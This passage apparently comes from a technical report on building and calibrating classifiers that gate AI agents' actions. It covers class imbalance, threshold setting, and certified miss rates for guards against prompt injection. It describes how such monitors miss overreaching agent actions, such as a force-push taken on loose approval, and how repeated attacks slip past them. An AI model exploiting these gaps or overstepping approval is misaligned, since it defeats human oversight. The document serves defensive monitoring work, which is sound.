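| Natural, 7.2% unsafe | 16,267 | 99.2% | 94.0% | 0.2% | 0.970 |
| Balanced | 2,336 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 0.9% | 0.950 |
| Balanced, no synthetic prompts | 1,078 | 93.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% | 0.952 |

The guard trained on natural proportions didn't collapse, and it ranked prompts slightly better than the one trained on balanced data. Chu and colleagues suggest that training on realistic proportions helps keep a guard from labeling too many prompts unsafe.

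The comparison can't separate the effect of proportions from that of quantity. The sizes of the two sets imply that both contain about 1,170 unsafe prompts, but that the balanced set lacks about 13,900 of the safe ones. The comparison therefore tests discarding, and as the theory predicts, the boundary moved towards the permits and the guard learned less about harmless prompts. If each version trained for one pass, the version trained on the natural set also received about seven times as many updates. Drawing balanced batches from the larger set would have tested the proportions without discarding anything.

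The differences are also small in absolute terms, and either could be due to chance. Of the 665 test prompts, 133 are unsafe. The natural version caught 125 of these and wrongly flagged 1 safe prompt, while the balanced version caught 128 and wrongly flagged 5.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) worked with much rarer classes in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*. They trained classifiers to recognize whether an action in a text-based game involves killing, stealing, deception or other harms, then used the scores to steer an agent away from such actions. Some harms had only about 100 examples, against nearly 20,000 actions without the harm. The researchers balanced the classes by discarding examples from the larger one, which leaves about 200 training examples for each of these rare harms. On new games, the classifiers averaged 89.6% recall but only 24.4% F1. The precision figures below are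 calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

| Harm | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 96% | 45% |
| Deception | 85% | 29% |
| Killing | 94% | 11% |
| Stealing | 98% | 6% |
| Unfairness | 67% | 1% |

About nine in ten of the actions that the classifier labeled as killing involved no killing. This is partly because the harms are rare, as was the case for the predictor of data-sharing preferences. Training on equal numbers of examples with and without the harm makes the problem worse, because the classifier learns to make predictions as if the harm occurred half the time. It is unclear how much worse, because no version was trained on the natural proportions.

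False alarms did less damage in these games than they would in a permission gate. The steering method compares the scores of the actions available at each moment, so raising all of them by the same amount changes nothing. A gate compares each score with a fixed threshold, so the same shift would make it decline many more acceptable actions.

A developer might choose the mixture of training examples by judgment, as Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did for DT-Guard, a 4-billion-parameter text moderator. They selected 811,897 examples, of which 55.4% were safe, 39.1% unsafe and 5.5% borderline. They wanted enough unsafe examples to learn from, enough safe ones to limit false declines, and some ambiguous cases. The borderline examples were those on which an annotating model's repeated verdicts disagreed.

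No experiment supports those proportions. Liu and colleagues varied the labels for the user's intent, the use of written reasoning and the later training on difficult cases, but kept the class mixture fixed. Their closest test to resampling selected examples by difficulty, not class, adding extra copies of those the model had misjudged in all three attempts. This raised the average F1 score from 0.860 to 0.864.

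None of these projects used resampling to repair a collapsed guard. TWGuard's natural version did not collapse, but it started from a model that already caught more than half of the unsafe prompts, and its imbalance was less than half that of Claude Code's approval records. The strongest evidence that resampling can prevent an early collapse is still Francazi and colleagues' image experiments with balanced batches. For a gate that has fitted the declines in its training data but misses new ones, the theory predicts that discarding examples will work better than copying them, and that moving the decision boundary will work better than either.

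### Generating synthetic declines

Synthetic declines can also change the limit, but only if they lie beyond the outer edge of the real ones. SMOTE, one of the most widely used methods, creates each new decline on the straight line between two existing ones, so it never places one beyond that edge. The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the outer edge of each class. If a linear gate's training data are separable, SMOTE therefore leaves its final boundary exactly where copying would.

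A synthetic decline beyond the edge does move the boundary. In the one-feature example, adding a decline at 0 would move it from −0.5 to about +0.1. This helps if the new example describes a real danger, but if it describes a harmless action, that single mistake pushes the boundary into the acceptable actions.

Loffredo and colleagues reduced this risk with a filter. They trained a small generative model on the rare class of a digit-recognition task and kept only new examples that the model rated about as likely as the real ones. They also removed unrepresentative examples from the common class. A linear classifier did better with this method than with random copying and discarding. But the filter favors typical examples, and a gate may most need atypical ones.

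Chu and colleagues took 882 safe prompts and had a language model with its refusals removed write three unsafe variants of each. Human annotators then filtered the roughly 2,650 results and kept 633, or 24%. A developer who labeled all the variants "unsafe" without checking could have added about 2,000 doubtful declines.

The last two rows of the TWGuard table compare the guard with and without synthetic prompts. With them, it wrongly flagged 5 safe prompts instead of 9 and caught 128 unsafe ones instead of 130. The area under the curve hardly changed, so the guard flagged fewer prompts but didn't rank them any better. The synthetic prompts may not be the cause, because the set that included them also had about twice as many safe prompts. Nearly half of the unsafe prompts in the collection are synthetic, so the test set probably contains many as well, and its results may overstate how well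 the guard handles prompts from real users.

### Collecting new declines

Only new verified declines add real information about dangerous actions. In the earlier simulation, for example, both error rates are 14.4% with 9,700 permits, 300 declines and the boundary in the best place. Another 9,700 permits would lower them to 14.2%, whereas another 300 declines would lower them to 11.9%.

Chatterji and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks that distinguish cats from dogs. They began with 2,500 examples of cats and 500 of dogs, and used weighted losses with early stopping. Adding only dogs raised balanced accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Adding only cats helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the network worse. Adding both in the original proportion was less than 2 points better than adding the dogs alone. Returns diminish, however. In their worst-case theory, halving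 the excess error takes eight times as many rare examples.

The number of examples a developer must label to find each decline depends heavily on where the examples come from. Chu and colleagues used automatic toxicity scores to select prompts for people to label. From about 21,000 distinct chatbot prompts, they selected 930 and found 48 unsafe ones. From about 76,000 posts on a Taiwanese forum, they selected 2,009 and found 621. The forum yielded a much higher share of unsafe examples, but its posts are not requests to an AI system. Attacks written by hired testers have a similar limitation, since they may not resemble what an agent does by accident. Automatic selection also tends to find the dangers that existing models already recognize. A developer who also labels some randomly chosen actions will find fewer declines for the same effort, but those declines are more likely to include the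 kinds that the gate misses.

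## Moving the threshold and measuring which failure has occurred

A developer can make a trained gate decline more often by raising its threshold, without retraining it. Changing the threshold doesn't change how the gate ranks actions, so it completely repairs some permissive gates but doesn't help others. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common bad actions are where the gate runs.

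### Setting the threshold from costs

Let M be the cost of permitting a bad action and F the cost of declining an acceptable one. If an action has probability p of being acceptable, permitting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)M and declining it has an expected cost of pF. Permitting is cheaper when

p > M/(M + F), or equivalently s > log(M/F).

The default threshold of 0 is right only if both errors do equal harm. If a missed dangerous action does as much harm as 50 false declines, the gate should permit only actions with p above 50/51, about 98%, which corresponds to a score of 3.9. It should decline an action that is 95% likely to be acceptable, because permitting it would do as much harm on average as 2.5 false declines, compared with 0.95 for declining it.

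This is the two-class case of a rule that Narasimhan and Menon (2021) prove in *Training Over-parameterized Models with Non-decomposable Objectives* for any number of classes and any table of gains. The rule needs true probabilities, and a gate's probabilities can be wrong for several reasons. A change in class proportions is the easiest to correct.

### Correcting for class proportions

By Bayes' rule, the score of a gate that has learned true probabilities is the sum of two terms:

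s = log[P(x | permit)/P(x | decline)] + log R.

The first term measures how much more typical the request x is of acceptable actions than of bad ones. R is the imbalance ratio in the training data. If the ratio in real use is R′, only the second term changes, and the corrected score is

s′ = s + log R′ − log R.

A gate might be trained on equal numbers of permits and declines, then used where 3% of actions are bad. Log R is then 0 and log R′ is 3.5. Under the training mix, an action with a score of −2 has a 12% chance of being acceptable. Its corrected score is about 1.5, or an 81% chance, because acceptable actions are much more common in use than in training. With the costs above, the gate should still decline the action, since 1.5 is below the threshold of 3.9. The developer could get the same decisions by leaving the scores alone and setting the threshold at 0.4.

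The correction assumes that bad actions in deployment look like those in training and differ only in how common they are. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this assumption often fails for rare classes, because a few training examples don't represent the variety of new ones.

### Adjusting after training or inside the loss

Logit adjustment after training is equivalent to moving the threshold. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) subtract a multiple τ of the log class frequency from each class's score. A gate then permits an action only when s − τ log R is positive, where s is the permit score minus the decline score and R is the ratio of permits to declines in the training data. With τ = 1 and 3% declines, the threshold on s is 3.5. This threshold minimizes balanced error, and a developer would choose the same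 one if a miss were 32 times as bad as a false decline.

Menon and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work on rare events and binary classifiers. They tested it on artificial data with two bell-curve classes, one making up 5% of the examples. An ideal classifier with the default threshold would miss about 35% of the rare class and misclassify 0.7% of the common one. Moving the threshold brings both error rates to about 8%, and the adjusted classifiers came close to that optimum.

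The logit-adjusted loss applies the same constant during training. A linear gate should give the same verdicts either way, but a neural network may settle on different parameters. The results did differ on four sets of images with unequal class sizes:

| Balanced error | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.2% | 61.6% | 53.1% | 38.7% |
| After training, τ = 1 | 22.6% | 58.2% | 49.7% | 34.0% |
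| After training, best τ | 19.1% | 57.9% | 49.6% | 33.8% |
| Inside the loss | 22.3% | 56.1% | 48.9% | 33.6% |

Adjusting inside the loss did slightly better at τ = 1. The row for the best τ somewhat overstates performance, since it reports whichever value worked best. Adjusting after training has a practical advantage for a gate, because an operator can change the threshold as soon as the relative harm of the two errors changes. A developer shouldn't do both, because the two shifts would add up to about 7, as if a miss were 1,000 times as harmful as a false decline.

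Both versions assume that the scores reflect true probabilities in the training population, which *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls the calibration assumption. Neural networks often violate it, so Menon and colleagues suggest calibrating the scores first or tuning τ. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead estimates the class proportions implicit in the trained model by averaging its predictions, and corrects for those rather than the label counts. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points in twelve comparisons on image benchmarks. For a two-class gate, all of these refinements are different ways to set the decision threshold.

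### What a new threshold can recover

Raising the threshold recovers the declines that a gate in state (c) misses, but it can't help a gate that gives every action the same score. Between these extremes, the more the scores of acceptable and unacceptable actions overlap, the more acceptable actions the gate wrongly declines for each additional unacceptable one it catches.

A threshold that catches every known bad action may still miss others. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to detect toxic text and drew boxes around the internal states that 10,000 harmful prompts produced. They then checked whether each classifier would flag every point inside the boxes. Every configuration of boxes contained points that the classifier would pass, even when the threshold was low enough to catch every harmful prompt in the evaluation set. Some of those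 points may not correspond to any real prompt, so the result shows that the classifiers aren't guaranteed to flag everything in the boxes, but it doesn't measure how often they fail.

A second test replaced the boxes with bell curves fitted to the harmful states. For the BERT-based classifier, coverage of those curves was 55% at a threshold that balanced the two error rates and 100% at the cautious threshold. The other two classifiers covered 80% and 90%. Two gates with similar test results can therefore differ in how much a small change in threshold matters.

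### Choosing the threshold on held-out data

When a gate has memorized its training data, its training scores are almost no help in choosing a threshold. Suppose its training declines all score below −10 and its training permits all score above +10. Every threshold between those values separates the training data perfectly. If new bad actions average +4 and new acceptable ones average +15, a threshold near 9 would separate most of them, but finding it would require held-out examples. The correction of 3.5 for class proportions would still permit most of the bad actions. Overfitting pushes training scores past the boundary in the same way when it cuts off the lower end of their distribution.

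Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, set a threshold this way. Their linear gate uses a language model's internal state to determine whether to apply a safety edit to its reasoning. They fitted the gate on 720 prompts and used another 180, half of them harmless, to choose the threshold. They chose the threshold that caught the most harmful requests while triggering on at most 5% of the harmless ones. On 500 new harmless requests, the gate triggered on 4.67%. The method does not guarantee so close a match, because 4 false triggers in 90 prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 11%.

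Held-out data can be too scarce to fit many thresholds. Narasimhan and Menon fitted a separate shift for each class to raise the lowest per-class recall. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the shifts raised it from 56% to 71%, close to the 73% reached by adjusting the loss. With 100 classes and about 50 held-out images for each, the shifts raised the lowest recall from 0% to 10% but cut average recall from 43% to 28%. Adding shifts to a network already trained with the adjusted loss reduced its lowest recall, because the shifts overfitted the held-out sample. A permission gate has one threshold to fit, so the risk of overfitting is much smaller.

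### One classifier at two settings

Anthropic published error rates for both stages of its prompted gate for Claude Code. The first stage answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The second stage rechecks only the actions that the first stage flagged, and writes out its reasoning before deciding.

| | False declines, real tool calls | Misses, real overreaching actions | Misses, synthetic data theft |
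|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage two can release an action but can't add a decline, so it can only lower the false-decline rate and raise the miss rate. A more permissive threshold has the same effect. Unlike a threshold change, though, stage two's reasoning may also distinguish actions that stage one couldn't.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many actions are bad. If 300 of 10,000 actions are bad, stage two releases about 790 acceptable actions and 31 bad ones, so it is worthwhile as long as a miss is less than about 25 times as harmful as a false decline. If only 10 are bad, it releases about 810 acceptable actions and one bad one, and the limit rises to nearly 800 times.

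The harm from a false decline also depends on how many there are. Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in total. At stage one's false-decline rate, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 denials after about 235 checked calls. With both stages, it would take about 5,000 checked calls.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but counted a loose approval as consent. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites the history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stricter threshold would probably also block many actions that users had approved.

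### A procedure for telling the states apart

The procedure needs declines that a person has verified, since careless labels can make a perfect gate look collapsed. The developer should also confirm that the gate can read its input. In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) built a classifier to sort patients' messages in Kinyarwanda by urgency. The model once loaded without its tokenizer, the component that divides text into units, and raised no error. It treated every word as unknown and gave every message the same answer with normal-looking probabilities, which Bayizere at first mistook for collapse into a single class.

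After those checks, four measurements identify the state:

1. Measure decline recall on the training data with the threshold at 0.
2. Measure the ranking on held-out data. Take every pair of one bad and one acceptable action, and count how often the bad one has the lower score. Guessing gives 50%.
3. Choose a threshold on one part of the held-out data, then measure decline recall and the false-decline rate on the rest.
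4. Repeat the training with several random seeds and compare the results.

| Training declines caught | Held-out ranking | State | Remedies that theory favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Near guessing | (a) | Longer training with class weights or balanced batches; better features or labels |
| Few | Good | (c) | A higher threshold |
| Nearly all | Good | (b), with a misplaced boundary | A threshold set on held-out data, or a larger decline margin |
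| Nearly all | Poor | (b) | New verified declines; better features |

In the first row, the developer needs to know whether training has stalled or the data contains nothing for the gate to learn. If the scores are still separating, weights and balanced batches speed up the separation. If they have stopped separating, weaker weight decay is easy to try. If that doesn't help, the gate may lack the context that distinguishes bad actions, or most bad actions may be labeled as permits.

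Some gates fall in the second row because training stopped early. In the earlier example of slow gradient descent, the gate scored bad actions below acceptable ones from the first step, thousands of steps before it declined any. Raising the threshold would have fixed the gate immediately.

If a gate already fits the declines in its training data, adding class weights and training for longer is the least supported remedy. Trying a new threshold takes almost no effort, so it should come before retraining with a larger decline margin.

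The third measurement is the one that matters for deployment, because a classifier can rank cases well on average and still have poor recall at a usable threshold. In Menon and colleagues' artificial problem, the best classifier ranks 98% of pairs correctly, but it catches only 69% of the rare class if it may decline no more than 1% of acceptable cases.

Differences between seeds help locate the cause. If only some runs collapse, the data contain enough signal and training is the problem, so a different starting point or a slower increase in the learning rate may fix it. If every run fails in the same way, the cause is more likely to be the data, labels or settings. Each run needs its own threshold, because a fixed one can turn a small shift in scores into a complete collapse, as may have happened in Feng's runs just below the cut-off.

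### When a gate passes by declining too much

A developer who checks only decline recall can approve a gate that declines nearly everything. A similar failure occurred with the triage classifier, which sorts messages into critical, urgent and routine. Bayizere accepted any version that recognized at least 95% of critical cases. One version passed with 97.5%, but it labeled 7,633 of the 7,793 urgent cases critical, and its recall on urgent cases was 0.8%. The same test rejected a version that still distinguished all three classes.

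Comparing the accepted version with a simple baseline revealed the problem. Its precision was 53.4%, while calling every critical and urgent case critical would give 53.5% on that test set. An automatic check for this kind of failure had missed the problem because it looked for precision below a fixed 50%. The replacement check computes the baseline from the test set and requires precision at least 10 percentage points above it, along with a minimum average score across the three classes. Bayizere describes the 10 points as a placeholder for a judgement that clinicians would have to make.

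The baseline precision for a permission gate is what it would get by declining every action, which equals the share of bad actions in the test set. This baseline is 3% on realistic data and 50% on balanced data, so a fixed minimum precision sets a very different standard on each. A limit on the false-decline rate avoids this problem.

### How few declines limit what a test can show

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 9 misses in 52 actions, so its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the 0.4% rate on ordinary traffic is only about 0.3% to 0.5%. More ordinary traffic would narrow the second interval but not the first.

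A gate that catches every bad action in a test may still have a nonzero miss rate. If its true miss rate is r, the chance that it catches 300 bad actions in a row is (1 − r)^300. That chance is about 5% when r is 1%, so 300 catches without a miss show only that the miss rate is probably below about 1%. With 50 catches in a row, the bound is about 6%.

Proving that a gate meets a target takes more examples the closer its true performance is to that target. Bayizere calculated how many critical cases a test needs for an 80% chance of showing that recall exceeds 91%:

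| True recall | Critical cases needed |
|---|---|
| 97% | 145 |
| 95% | 365 |
| 93% | 1,535 |

These numbers assume independent cases. The triage test set had 17,942 messages, but software generated them from nine sentences by changing the greeting, timing and closing line. A model that misclassifies one of those sentences is likely to misclassify thousands of messages, so the set is closer to nine independent examples. The same applies to a log in which an agent repeats one dangerous command, and to many synthetic variants of a single attack. A developer should count the distinct incidents and keep all variants of each on the same side of the split.

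### Setting a guaranteed miss rate

A developer can choose a maximum miss rate and let a statistical test pick the threshold, rather than picking one and hoping its recall holds up. The procedure tries thresholds on held-out data and keeps the most permissive one that passes. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) extended this to prompted models that return only a verdict, with the prompt taking the place of the threshold.

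Their simpler method generates 20 candidate prompts and counts how many held-out attacks each one misses. It uses each count to compute an upper bound on the true miss rate, raised to account for testing 20 prompts. Among the prompts whose bound is below the target, it picks the one that permits the most harmless requests. The other method repeatedly rewrites prompts based on the results, and limits how much it learns from the held-out attacks so that the bounds stay valid. The target confidence was 90% for both methods. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on new examples of instructions hidden in outside text.

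| Highest miss rate allowed | Fixed prompts: attacks missed / harmless permitted | Rewritten prompts: attacks missed / harmless permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% / 84% | 2% / 58% |
| 20% | 12% / 86% | 11% / 86% |
| 30% | 25% / 88% | 20% / 86% |

An ordinary prompt missed 60% of the attacks and permitted 90% of the harmless requests. Every certified prompt in the study stayed within its target on the test data. In 4 of 12 prompt-injection settings, the method could not certify any prompt in the fixed set, but rewriting always produced one it could certify.

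The guarantee still depends on having enough declines. Certifying a 1% miss rate with 90% confidence takes 230 held-out declines without a miss for a single threshold, and 528 if the developer tests 20 candidate thresholds with the same allowance for repeated attempts. Anthropic's 9 misses in 52 would support an upper limit of about 26% on the miss rate.

It also assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so a new agent, a new group of users or a new kind of attack can invalidate it. An attacker who keeps trying also breaks this assumption. When Jawad and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts per attack, two prompts written without a risk limit let about 80% of attacks through. The prompt certified at 10% let through no more than 7%, although the guarantee did not cover repeated attempts.
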